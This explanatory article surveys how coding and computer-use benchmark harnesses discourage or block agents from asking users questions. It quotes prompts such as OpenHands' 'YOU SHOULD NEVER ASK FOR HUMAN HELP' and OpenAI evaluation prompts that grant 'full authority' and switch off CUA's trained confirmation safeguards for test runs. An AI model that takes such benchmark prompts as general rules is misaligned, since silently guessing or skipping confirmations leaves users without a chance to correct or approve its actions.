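# Agent harness prompts that tell models not to ask the user

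## What is an agent harness, and how can it stop a model from asking?

An agent harness is the program that lets a language model act on a computer. A model by itself only takes in and produces text. To fix a bug or fill in a web form, it needs a harness to give it the task, carry out the commands it writes and return the results. The model and harness together make an agent. Many writers call the harness a "scaffold". Some use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the run, such as standing instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" for the software that runs the agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for both, because in practice a harness keeps rebuilding the instructions and tool definitions during the run.

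*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines an agent harness as the external system that determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call and when the run may stop. According to the paper, an agent that has just received feedback can keep acting, ask for information, check its progress or stop. Many harnesses, especially those that researchers use to score models on benchmarks, remove the option of asking. Some include an instruction not to ask the user questions, while others give the model no one to ask. In both cases, the model has to guess whatever the request left out.

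### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. Stripped of detail, it works like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. First come the standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, and a list of the tools the model may call. Then come notes on the working directory, on which folders the agent may write to and on when to ask permission for a command. The user's message, which states the job, comes last. This is the task prompt.
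2. The model produces output. The output is either a tool call, meaning a structured request such as "run this shell command", or an ordinary message in words.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. Codex sends the entire history each time, so every query includes the original instructions (until the history grows too long and the harness compresses it).
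4. If it is a message with no tool call, the loop ends and control goes back to the user.

In the last step, the model sends a closing message, which usually reports on the work but, as Bolin notes, may also be a follow-up question. If the user answers, the harness adds the answer to the history and the loop starts again.

*How the agent loop works*, an Anthropic guide for developers who build on the company's coding agent, Claude Code, describes a run in which the model asks no questions. The user writes "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and reruns the tests, which now pass. It then reports this in one sentence, and the run ends because that message contains no tool call. A developer can also cap the number of tool-using turns or the money spent. Neither cap is on by default,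 and a run that reaches one ends with an error code instead of a result.

Benchmark harnesses tend to end a run differently, because no user is waiting to read a message. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early harness for software tasks that gave the model commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and a `submit` command that gathered the edits into a patch and closed the session. If a run exceeded its budget of $4 per task, the harness submitted whatever edits existed. The smaller mini-SWE-agent follows the same pattern. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) walks through its code, which sends an error back to the model after a badly formatted reply and continues the loop. The loop ends when the model submits its work or the run reaches a spending or step limit.

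The pattern is still current. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark, describes a six-phase loop that it says mainstream harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex share in outline. After each model call, the harness classifies the output as either a tool call or a final delivery. The benchmark's main tools handle files, shell commands, the web and helper agents, and another set operates a desktop, but none is for asking a person questions. The harness would presumably treat a question written as plain text as a final delivery.

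### SWE-bench and its missing information

Much of the research on coding agents uses SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a GitHub issue (a public bug report or request) that the project has since resolved. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent never saw. The edited code must pass the tests that failed before the human fix, and must still pass those that already worked.

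People write GitHub issues to start a conversation, but the benchmark keeps only the opening message. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument and closes with "Is there anything I am missing?" To pass, the agent must make the function issue a deprecation warning in the exact words the maintainers chose in a later discussion. A human contributor could have asked whether to make the argument work or retire it, but the agent can't ask anyone or see that discussion.

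SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude tasks like that. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. It found that 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified descriptions and 61.1% had tests that might reject a correct solution. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, which OpenAI concedes was probably too many, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of those that remained. This makes the ban on questions much fairer, since an agent that cannot ask questions should get tasks it can complete without them.

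The filter still let flawed tasks through. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. The review covered tasks the model struggled with, so the rate for all 500 is surely lower. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of these flaws and because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

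### Questions, permission requests and early endings

An agent can stop for several reasons that look much alike to the user. It may ask a clarifying question that only the user can answer, such as which database the new project should use. It may make a permission request, asking for a yes or no before it takes a step it has already chosen, such as deleting some files. Or it may just stop, with a message that the work is done or half done, or that it can continue if the user likes.

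Anthropic's documentation on user input describes separate mechanisms for permission requests and clarifying questions. The harness makes a permission request when the model calls a tool that no rule has approved in advance, whether or not the model meant to ask anything. To ask a clarifying question, the model has to call a dedicated tool, `AskUserQuestion`, with one to four questions and two to four suggested answers to each. Both pause the run until a reply arrives, however long that takes. An ordinary message ends the loop instead of pausing it. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, makes a similar distinction. According to its architecture page *Agent*, an action that needs confirmation puts the agent into a waiting state, while a plain message returns from the step.

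Permission requests, clarifying questions and early endings are easy to confuse, but we can infer little about one from evidence about another. Claude Code has a mode named `bypassPermissions`, which runs nearly every allowed tool without approval, except tools that require a person's input. An agent in that mode makes almost no permission requests but can still ask which date format the user wants. An instruction to keep going until the job is finished (a persistence instruction) is meant to prevent early endings. Read strictly, it doesn't restrict clarifying questions, though a model may interpret it more broadly. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, describe the permission check as an optional step in the loop before sensitive tools run. They say that whether an agent asks for feedback on the task depends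 on its prompt.

### Three ways to prevent a question

The simplest way to stop a model from asking is to add an instruction to the system prompt or task prompt. The instruction can be not to ask for clarification, or to make a reasonable assumption and continue. It can be absolute or allow exceptions. The model can still write a question, and whether it does depends on how well it follows instructions.

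A harness can also stop a model from asking by giving it no way to reach the user. SWE-agent has special commands for opening, searching, editing and submitting, but none for contacting a person. In Claude Code, a developer can remove the option by accident. Anthropic warns that an agent restricted to a list of tools cannot ask clarifying questions unless the list includes `AskUserQuestion`. Subagents, which a main agent starts to do part of a job, do not get this tool.

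A model usually has no way to reach the user when the agent runs in headless, or non-interactive, mode, where a script or scheduled job starts it and nobody sits at the terminal. Anthropic's guide to running Claude Code this way describes an option for unattended runs, `--permission-prompts none`, which removes the tools that need a person's answer, including the question tool. If the model then attempts something that needs approval, the harness refuses and returns a message that nobody can approve the request and that the model should not retry. The run then continues. Another setting, `dontAsk`, denies calls to the question tool even if the developer has explicitly allowed it. When a call is denied, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

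The remaining way is to let the model ask but give it no real answer. When the model writes a message where the harness expected an action, the harness replies in the user's place with a fixed text, perhaps telling the model to continue as it thinks best. This text appears in the history where a real answer would. SWE-agent, by Yang and colleagues, does something similar. When the model's output does not fit the required format of a thought plus a command, the harness returns an error and asks the model to try again until it produces a valid command. A bare question contains no command, so it would presumably get the same error, although the error message was written to correct formatting and is not presented as a user's reply.

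A single harness can use several of these at once.

### One ticket in four settings

Suppose someone files the ticket "make the export use the right date format". The export function writes 4 March 2026 as 03/04/2026, month first, while the web interface writes it as 2026-03-04. The person who filed the ticket sends the exports to an office in London and wants 04/03/2026, but nothing in the code or the ticket mentions London.

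Every case starts the same way. The model receives the system prompt, the tool list and the ticket. It searches the code for date formatting, and the harness returns the two places where it appears. The model now knows from the ticket that the current format is wrong, and it has found one other format in use nearby, but it can't tell from the files whether that format is the right one.

In the harness whose prompt forbids questions, the instruction to make reasonable assumptions is in the history the model reads before every action. The model sensibly guesses 2026-03-04, changes the export, runs the existing tests and submits. It may well add a note that it assumed the international format. In a product, the user could read the note and object, but in a benchmark the hidden test requires 04/03/2026, so the run fails.

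Without the instruction not to ask, a model that has only tools for searching, editing, running commands and submitting might write a question in plain text, such as which format the export should use. In a headless run of the Codex type, that message ends the turn and the model gets no reply. The script that started the job receives the question as its final output, with the export unchanged. The harness may log this as a success, since the loop ended normally. In a harness like SWE-agent's, the model would more likely get a complaint about formatting and a request to try again. Its next attempt has to contain a command, so it will probably guess, as before.

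With a scripted reply, the model asks the same question and within moments is told to proceed with whatever approach it considers best. As far as it can tell from its history, the user declined to answer. So it changes the export to 2026-03-04 and submits. It makes the same wrong guess after one more model call, but the trajectory (the full record of the run) now contains a sensible question and a useless reply to it.

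In an interactive session, the model calls the question tool and offers the two date formats it found, plus day-first. The harness pauses and displays the choices. The user picks day-first, and the harness returns the question and answer as the result of the tool call. The model then edits the export and runs the tests. If the model has no question tool, it can ask in an ordinary message, which ends the turn. The user's reply starts a new turn with the whole history attached.

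Then the model tries to regenerate last month's files, and the harness stops it because the command overwrites data and no rule allows it without approval. The user sees the command and clicks "allow". This is a permission request. A user who had seen only this request would have approved overwriting a month of exports without learning which date format the new files would use.

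## What do coding benchmark harnesses tell the model about asking?

When an OpenHands agent writes to the user during a SWE-bench run, the harness replies with a message telling the agent never to ask for human help. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent instead require a command in every response, so a question on its own counts as a formatting mistake. When a model stops using its tools, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, has a stock message asking it to go on "using your best judgement". By default, none of these harnesses answers a model's questions.

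### OpenHands: "YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP"

The OpenHands agent itself can ask questions. In *OpenHands*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) write that the platform's main agent, CodeActAgent, can at each step either run code or write to people in ordinary language to ask for clarification or confirmation. They treat this as an advantage over rival systems. In their comparison of 12 agent frameworks, OpenHands is one of four that allow what they call human-AI collaboration, where a person can, for example, interrupt the agent or give it more instructions while it works. SWE-agent is not one of the four.

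A benchmark run has no human user, so the harness supplies the replies. OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness*, a guide for developers who want to add a benchmark, tells them to supply a function called `user_response_fn`. The harness executes the agent's commands and code. When the agent produces something the harness can't execute, usually a message, the harness calls `user_response_fn` and returns its text as the user's reply. The agent continues until it completes the task or reaches the maximum number of steps.

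The guide's example is a function for SWE-bench. Its reply begins "Please continue working on the task on whatever approach you think is suitable." The second line is an instruction to send the answer to the user as a message and then run an exit command if the agent has solved the task. The third line is "IMPORTANT: YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP."

In the earlier ticket about the export's date format, an agent that asks whether the dates should be day-first gets these three lines. It would get the same lines if it had asked about something else or said it was done, because the function's reply doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. The harness also doesn't distinguish questions from other messages. In Wang and colleagues' minimal example agent, the code checks whether the model's output is a finish command, a shell command, Python or a browser action, and treats anything else as a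 message.

The guide describes this as simulating user interaction, but a simulated user is usually a second model that has the missing information and can provide it. OpenHands also has this kind of simulated user. *SWE Interact* documents a separate SWE-bench script in which GPT-4o plays the user.

The ban also arrives late. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) reprints instructions that the agent received at the start of a SWE-bench run in late 2024. OpenHands had kept a task prompt from Anthropic that suggested five steps: explore the repository, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the source code, rerun the script and think about edge cases. None of these steps involves the user. The agent gets the scripted reply only after it has written a message, so the reply can prevent later questions but not the first, and an agent that works silently to the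 end never sees it.

#### The option to give up

An agent that keeps writing messages gets a fourth line saying it can give up by running the exit command. The line probably appears the second time the agent writes, although according to a comment in the code it appears on the third attempt to talk to the user. The function adds the line once the history contains two user messages. The task is normally the first of these, and the first scripted reply is the second.

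An agent gives up with the same exit command that ends a successful run. The benchmark then evaluates the result, so an agent that gives up on the export ticket without editing anything fails the hidden test and gets the same score as one that guessed the wrong format.

The count is also crude because it includes messages that contain no question. The second line of the reply instructs the agent to send its finished answer as a message. If the agent sends the answer in a separate message, it triggers the scripted reply again, including the ban, and moves closer to the offer to give up.

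#### What the reply is for

According to the guide, the function keeps behaviour consistent across evaluation runs and prevents the agent "from getting stuck waiting for human input". It is meant for testing whether an agent can complete tasks "with minimal human intervention".

These are good reasons to have an automatic reply, since a single question could otherwise hold up a run indefinitely. They are weaker reasons for the line in capitals, because the first line alone would get the agent moving again and would be just as consistent from run to run. The ban presumably saves steps, since every further question would use up one of a limited number and get the same reply, but the guide gives no reason for the wording.

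#### Outside the benchmark, and since

OpenHands also applied the ban outside benchmarks. In a copy of its code from June 2025, OpenHands sends a nearly identical reply by default whenever someone launches the agent's backend directly from the command line. The reply ends with "IMPORTANT: YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN RESPONSE." According to a note in the code, the function should get the agent "to proceed without asking for more input, or finish the interaction". A user at the keyboard therefore can't answer the agent's questions unless they switch off the automatic reply, in which case the harness reads their answer from the terminal. The code also has a setting that ends the run as soon as the agent asks for a message from the user.

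The harness gives contradictory instructions when a person resumes a session that ended in an error. Its opening message includes "do NOT resume your task. Ask me about it." Under the default settings, an agent that asks then receives a reply saying it should never ask for a human response.

The SWE-bench wording may no longer be in use. The guide still includes it, but the sample settings on the same page name Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests the example dates from around 2024. OpenHands has since begun moving its benchmarks to a separate repository, built for a new version of the agent. The notes there include a sample log line for one task that appears to show eight messages from the agent and three from the user. One of those three would be the task itself, so the new harness probably still sends some kind of automatic reply, though its text may differ. The collection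 also includes a safety benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, in which the agent can interact with simulated characters in a workplace, so a single rule for all of its benchmarks would make little sense.

The idea of banning questions is older than SWE-bench. AutoGPT, an open-source program that became popular in spring 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop on goals the user typed in, and its prompt listed "No user assistance" among its constraints. Wang and colleagues' comparison lists AutoGPT, too, as lacking human-AI collaboration. OpenHands' developers need not have borrowed the line, since anyone writing a prompt for an unattended agent might come up with something similar.

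### SWE-agent's "autonomous programmer"

The SWE-agent prompts that Yang and colleagues print in an appendix contain no rule against asking. The system prompt opens with "You are an autonomous programmer" and explains the file editor, the commands and the response format. The model may then receive a demonstration, which is a record of an earlier run that solved its task. Finally, it receives the issue, followed by instructions that begin "Now, you're going to solve this issue on your own."

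The phrase "on your own" may mean that the model should work without help, which could be read as a ban on asking the user. But the sentence often comes right after a worked demonstration, where it could just as well mean "now it's your turn". The paper's commentary on the prompts doesn't explain this phrase or the word "autonomous". It does explain the warning that the environment does not support interactive sessions, which could also be mistaken for a ban. The warning is about programs such as vim that wait for keyboard input, and the authors attribute this limitation to the Docker containers (isolated environments) in which the agent runs.

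They say much more about the six tips at the end of the prompt. They ran the agent on development tasks, looked through the records for mistakes, and wrote tips to prevent them. The tips tell the model, among other things, to reproduce the bug first, to try a different command when one fails, and to check its indentation after an edit. None covers an issue that leaves out something the model needs to know. The closest one is for bugs involving a particular input file, such as an image. It says that if the model wants to understand how to supply the file, it should search the repository to see whether someone has already done it. This is sensible advice when the answer is in the code, but in the export ticket, the code doesn't show that the files go to London.

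#### Where a question ends up

SWE-agent's required response format stops the model from asking a question. Each response must contain a thought, in a "discussion" field, and a command. If either is missing, the model gets an error message that begins "Your output was not formatted correctly". After three malformed responses in a row, the run ends and the harness submits whatever edits exist.

Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus on the full benchmark and on a 300-task subset, and only two runs in total ended because the model kept giving invalid responses. An invalid response could be a question or a botched command. The figure doesn't show how often the models asked a question once and then complied.

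A question can also disappear from the model's history during the run. Once the model produces a valid command, SWE-agent removes the malformed response and its error message from that history (the paper's main text adds that the first error message stays). Yang and colleagues say that this saves space and that a history of only well-formed responses seems to encourage more of them, an effect they call "momentum". They had formatting mistakes in mind, but if the malformed response was a question, the model would probably continue from a history that omits it.

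A model can ask a question without breaking SWE-agent's format by putting it in the discussion field and adding a command underneath. For example, it can write "Should the dates be day-first?" and then search for the word "locale". SWE-agent runs the search, saves the discussion text, and carries on. Nobody answers the question, but it stays in the record. This complicates counting how often a model asks, because a model may raise a doubt in its notes without expecting a reply.

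Yang and colleagues write that others can and should adapt the prompts to their own purposes. One later version is *SWE-Agent System Prompt* on PromptHub, a site where people share prompts. It suits models that call tools through a built-in interface, and it keeps the "autonomous programmer" opening. It requires exactly one tool call in every response instead of a written command, so a model that asks a question must still call a tool in the same response.

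Benchmark prompts still often mention autonomy. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) reprints one for AppWorld, a benchmark in which the agent does everyday jobs by calling functions in apps such as Spotify. The prompt is written as a message from a user who introduces themselves as "your supervisor", gives a name, email address and phone number, and wants the work done "fully autonomously" and, a few lines later, "completely autonomously". The model must make one or more function calls in each turn until it marks the task as complete or runs out of turns. Like SWE-agent's opening, these phrases describe how the agent should work and don't mention questions, but a model could reasonably take them as a reason not to ask.

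### mini-SWE-agent: one bash command per response

mini-SWE-agent, from the same team, reduces the harness to about a hundred lines of code plus some supporting files. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* quotes its system prompt, which opens with "You are a helpful assistant that can interact with a computer." The autonomous programmer is gone. The rule that matters for questions comes next: "Your response must contain exactly ONE bash code block with ONE command". (Bash is the standard command language on Linux. The prompt lets the model join several commands into one line.) A section headed THOUGHT goes with the command, and it can hold an unanswered question just as SWE-agent's discussion field can.

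A question without a command is a format error. A model could satisfy the format by putting its question in a command such as `echo "Which date format?"`, but the shell would only print the question back.

Unlike its predecessor, mini-SWE-agent keeps its full history. SWE-agent's introduction to the program explains that each step only adds to this history, so the model sees the same text the researcher later reads. A rejected question therefore stays in the history, followed by the error message. The developers recommend this design for debugging and for fine-tuning (further training a model on examples).

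They don't present the one-command rule as a way to prevent questions. They say the model writes its command as plain text so that the harness can work "with literally any model", including those with no built-in way of calling tools. Bash is the only tool because newer models no longer need the special editing and search commands of 2024. That argument still appears in SWE-agent's notes for version 2.3.0. A tool for asking the user would add to a program whose main attraction is how little it contains.

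The SWE-bench team also keeps the harness bare to compare models fairly. On the main leaderboard, a high score may come from a clever harness as much as from a good model. On a separate leaderboard called Bash Only, every model works through mini-SWE-agent with the same configuration, which is supposed to allow an "apples-to-apples comparison" of the models themselves. The team says it does not tune the set-up for higher scores and changes the prompt only to make it clearer and fairer.

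Letting models ask questions would make such a comparison harder. If one model asked a person about the date format and got an answer, while another guessed, their scores would no longer measure the same thing. The team doesn't discuss this problem, and it isn't a decisive reason to rule out questions. Noticing missing information is arguably part of being good at the job, and a simulated user with the same facts for every model could keep the comparison fair. But the simulated user would be a second model in the harness, and its mistakes would affect the scores.

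Other projects copy the configuration, including the format rule. EvalScope's *swe bench verified mini agentic* describes an agent loop that mirrors mini-SWE-agent's settings for SWE-bench. By default the model now calls bash through the built-in tool interface, and models without one use a single code block per turn instead. In both cases bash is the only way to act, and the model finishes by printing a fixed marker followed by its patch.

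CooperBench's *agent config* adapts the mini-SWE-agent prompt for several agents at once, adding a line that names each agent and lists its teammates. The next line still requires each response to contain one bash block with one command, even though the agent has teammates. The task begins "Please solve this issue".

### Inspect's continue message

UK AISI, a government body that tests AI models, built Inspect as a general framework for evaluations. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents Inspect's standard agent. (ReAct is a common agent loop in which the model reasons before each tool call.) The default prompt begins "You are a helpful assistant attempting to submit the best possible answer." It explains how tool calls work and instructs the model to report its answer with a `submit()` tool. It does not forbid or invite questions.

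If the model writes a message without calling a tool, Inspect replies in the user's place: "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." The reply also reminds the model to call `submit()` if it has finished. OpenHands uses the same mechanism, but Inspect's reply doesn't forbid asking the user.

UK AISI addresses a different problem from OpenHands. It writes in its documentation that models sometimes announce a tool call without making it, or talk about submitting an answer without doing so. This is "typically an oversight", and a nudge fixes it. A harness that stopped at the first message without a tool call would discard runs in which the model had only made this kind of mistake.

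However, the check only tests whether the message came with a tool call, so a model that stops to ask about the date format gets the same nudge as one that omitted the call by mistake. For the model that asked, "best judgement" amounts to an instruction to guess. The message is still milder than OpenHands' because it doesn't suggest that the question was wrong, and a model could reasonably respond by noting its assumption in the final answer.

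Developers can change almost all of this. They can replace the continue message, write code that decides when to send one, or remove the `submit()` tool. Without that tool, the run ends by default when the model stops calling tools, so if the model stops to ask a question, the run ends with that question. Developers can also allow several attempts. Inspect then scores each submission and lets the model try again if it was wrong. In the export ticket, the model could submit 2026-03-04, learn that it was wrong, and try the day-first format. It would then reach the right answer by elimination, without knowing why it was right. UK AISI justifies this option by comparing the model to an engineer who tries several fixes and runs the tests after each.

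#### A tool for asking

Of these frameworks, only Inspect documents a dedicated tool for asking a real person questions during an evaluation. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* describes two ways to involve a person. In the first, someone connects to a running evaluation and can watch, interrupt and send the agent messages. The example commands do this with Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In the second, the developer gives the model a tool called `ask_user()`, which sends the person in charge a question as a form with text boxes, yes-or-no fields or a list of choices. Inspect can alert that person through Slack, email or text message.

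The stated purpose is "better modeling how agents accomplish tasks in real world settings". OpenHands' guide treats an agent that waits for a human as a fault to prevent, while Inspect includes waiting as part of the feature. With Inspect's recommended set-up for human involvement, a question can hold up a task until someone connects with a program that can display the form.

Both positions make sense for their purposes. A team that runs 500 SWE-bench tasks overnight can't have someone on call for each one, but anyone studying how an agent and a supervisor work together learns little when the supervisor is a fixed string of text. Inspect logs every intervention, so a reader can at least tell which runs had human help.

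The `ask_user()` tool is off unless a developer adds it. Even then, if the model writes its question as an ordinary message instead of calling the tool, the default continue message still goes out, and the model is back to using its best judgement.

### The reasons compared

These developers' reasons all concern how to run a test. OpenHands wants runs that don't stall, SWE-bench's team wants to test every model under the same conditions, and UK AISI wants to help models recover when they fail to call a tool. None of them argues that a good coding agent should avoid asking. OpenHands comes closest when it mentions completing tasks with minimal human intervention, but even there it is describing what some evaluations measure.

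The wording sometimes goes beyond those reasons. OpenHands includes the instruction "YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP", which isn't limited to the current run and doesn't mention a benchmark or an absent user. A model that reads it has no way to know that the rule exists for the convenience of a test. OpenHands could have truthfully told the model about its situation by writing that nobody is available to answer during this run. The format errors in SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent are less sweeping because they reject only the form of the response and don't address whether the question was a good one.

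| Harness | Exact wording | Mechanism | What happens to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, SWE-bench example | "YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP" | Scripted reply with an explicit ban | The model gets the fixed reply, later with an option to give up |
| OpenHands, command line, June 2025 | "YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN RESPONSE" | Scripted reply with an explicit ban, on by default | The model gets the fixed reply, unless the user has switched it off |
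| SWE-agent, from Yang and colleagues | "solve this issue on your own" | No explicit ban; every response needs a command | Alone, it causes a format error, and a third malformed response in a row ends the run; beside a command, it goes unanswered |
| mini-SWE-agent, in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* | "exactly ONE bash code block with ONE command" | Format rule; bash is the only tool | Alone, it causes a format error and the loop continues; beside a command, it goes unanswered |
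| Inspect's standard agent, from UK AISI | "using your best judgement" | Scripted reply without a ban | The model gets the continue message |
| Inspect with `ask_user()`, from UK AISI | None | Optional question tool | A person can answer, and the run can wait for them |

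## What do computer-use benchmark harnesses tell the model?

In computer use, the model operates a desktop or browser through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. The harness sends the model a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type, and the harness carries it out and sends the next screenshot. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced one such model, CUA, which ran the company's web-browsing agent, Operator. CUA repeats this cycle until it decides that the task is complete or that it needs user input.

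A computer-use agent often needs different things from the user than a coding agent does. On SWE-bench, a bad edit only spoils a copy of a repository, but an agent in a browser may be logged in to someone's accounts, where it can buy the wrong item or send an email that nobody can take back. Many of its questions are therefore requests for permission, and others are about things only the user should supply, such as a password. OpenAI trained CUA to ask for confirmation before it submits an order, sends an email or finalises anything else with outside effects. CUA also asks the user to enter login details and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out.

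A benchmark run has no customer to confirm an order, so some harnesses give the model passwords and blanket permission in advance. Others remove the user from the system altogether, and a few newer ones have a second model play the user.

### OSWorld's three special outputs

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives models 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop, such as clearing Amazon's cookies from the browser or filling in a spreadsheet. At each step, the model either writes Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys, or returns `WAIT` to pause, `DONE` to declare the task finished or `FAIL` to declare that it can't be done. The run ends at `DONE`, at `FAIL` or at the step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments. A script then checks the state of the computer.

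The prompt, which the paper prints in full, requires a short reflection followed by code or a special output, and ends "NEVER EVER RETURN ME ANYTHING ELSE." None of the permitted outputs is a question, so the prompt, like mini-SWE-agent's one-command rule, excludes questions without mentioning them. It also includes the computer's password, which the model should "feel free to use" for administrator rights, so the model doesn't need to ask for it.

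#### Stopping at an infeasible task

A model can stop early and still score only by returning `FAIL`. Xie and colleagues included 30 impossible tasks, because the people who originally asked wanted a feature that the software had dropped or never had. A model gets full credit for returning `FAIL` on one of these tasks and no credit for returning it on any other.

The prompt discourages `FAIL`, telling the model to "try your best to do the task". A good reason to discourage it, though perhaps not the actual motive, is that an agent that returned `FAIL` at once on every task would have scored 8.1%, higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input tested. The best combination scored 12.24%.

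Returning `FAIL` is a poor substitute for asking a question, because it means the task can't be done, which is wrong if the task is possible but the instruction is unclear. In that case the model should guess, since a guess could still score.

In practice, unclear and impossible tasks were hard to tell apart. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the benchmark's maintainers repaired it by working through about 300 reported problems. One task was to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth was already unavailable, which an agent could reasonably call either done or infeasible. Some tasks didn't make clear whether the agent had to download an image from the image editor GIMP, which is impossible, or could download it by any method. The team had also marked a task in the code editor VS Code as infeasible because nobody had thought of installing an extension.

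XLANG Lab reworded some instructions but mostly changed the scoring instead. If an instruction to join two data files doesn't specify what to do with the header rows, any valid way of joining them now gets full marks. This is fairer to an agent that can't ask, and much more lenient than SWE-bench's hidden tests. But it makes guessing look safer than it is, because a real user usually wants one particular result.

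### OpenAI's evaluation prompts

OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) contains the prompts used to produce CUA's scores on three benchmarks. The OSWorld prompt begins with the task, then gives tips, passwords and these instructions: "You have full authority to execute any action without my permission ..." It also allows the model to stop and state that the task is infeasible.

This prompt is meant to switch off the confirmations that OpenAI had trained into the model. The company's announcement of CUA shows the same prompt and also lists user confirmations among Operator's safeguards. The two are compatible because a disposable virtual machine contains nothing worth protecting, and a run that waits for approval would never finish. But if CUA followed the prompt, its 38.1% score on OSWorld measures the model without a safeguard that Operator's customers had.

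Taken literally, the OSWorld prompt forbids only requests for permission. OpenAI's example task is "Could you tone down the brightness of my photo?", which doesn't specify how much. CUA could ask about that without asking for confirmation, but asking would do little good because no user is watching.

The prompts for WebArena go further. WebArena uses self-hosted websites that imitate services such as an online shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. OpenAI wrote separate tips for each site, but the example for every site contains the same rule: "DO NOT ask the user any question if you encounter an issue!" This covers clarifying questions as well as permission requests. Another line forbids the polite offer of more help at the end ("DO NOT ASK ME IF I NEED ANYTHING ELSE"). The prompts also include a warning that an answer in the wrong format earns "no reward at all!!!" and an instruction to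 answer "N/A" if the task seems impossible.

OpenAI added nothing to the questions in WebVoyager, a benchmark that runs on live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps. So its instruction not to ask the user applied only on imitation websites. That is the right place for it, whether or not OpenAI planned it that way, because an order placed by mistake only matters on a real site.

CUA scored 87.0% on WebVoyager and 58.1% on WebArena. The two benchmarks use different tasks, and OpenAI describes most of WebVoyager's as relatively simple, so the gap is not evidence that forbidding questions lowers scores. A task's wording can also remove the need to ask the user. For example, one browsing task in OpenAI's announcement is to finish a grammar quiz on the Cambridge Dictionary site "without login".

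### Agents built to call the user

ByteDance's model UI-TARS has a `CallUser()` action, which *UI-TARS* (2025) lists alongside clicking, typing and scrolling. It is for cases where the user has to step in, such as login or authentication. The action takes no text, so any explanation has to go in the "thought" that the model writes before each action.

`CallUser()` is also one of two terminal actions, along with `Finished()`. In a benchmark run with no user, calling for one would presumably end the attempt, and the harness would score the computer's state at that point. The developers encouraged trial and error instead, "especially in ambiguous situations", as one of the patterns they prompted for when generating thoughts to add to the training data.

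Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, gives the user a much larger role (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). If a request is unclear, its lead model, the Orchestrator, asks the user about it before planning. The Orchestrator then drafts a plan, which the user can edit and must accept before work starts. It assigns steps to a web-browsing agent, a coding agent, a file agent or the user.

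Once work is under way, the Orchestrator uses a short description of the user to decide when to involve them. According to this description, the user can clarify the task, help when the agents are stuck and solve CAPTCHAs, but the other agents should do their best first. Mozannar and colleagues wanted to interrupt the user as little as possible. They arrived at the wording by trying the system out, and they concede that they had no clear signal for when an interruption is right.

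Permission requests go through a separate mechanism, the action guard. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval and scrolling never does. Another model judges whether to ask about "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button.

#### What happens to the user in a benchmark run

To run Magentic-UI on automated benchmarks, Mozannar and colleagues removed the user from the team, dropped the requirement to accept the plan and approved every action automatically. The Orchestrator cannot send questions to a user who isn't on the team, so Magentic-UI needs no rule against asking, whereas OpenAI had to rely on CUA following an instruction not to ask.

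Running autonomously with OpenAI's o4-mini model, Magentic-UI correctly answered 42.5% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark that mixes web research, file reading and some coding, while people score 92%. It scored 27.6% on AssistantBench, which requires long web searches, and 82.2% on WebVoyager, where the team used only the browsing agent.

Mozannar and colleagues then put a simulated user back in for 162 GAIA questions, testing two versions. One was o4-mini, a stronger model than the GPT-4o that ran all of Magentic-UI's own agents. The other was also GPT-4o, but it had a human-written plan for solving each question and instructions not to give away the answer. Either user could comment on Magentic-UI's plan, help when asked, and supply a final answer if Magentic-UI had none.

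| Set-up | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which it asked for help | Requests per question, when it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | None | None |
| Stronger model as user | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| User with the human-written plan | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

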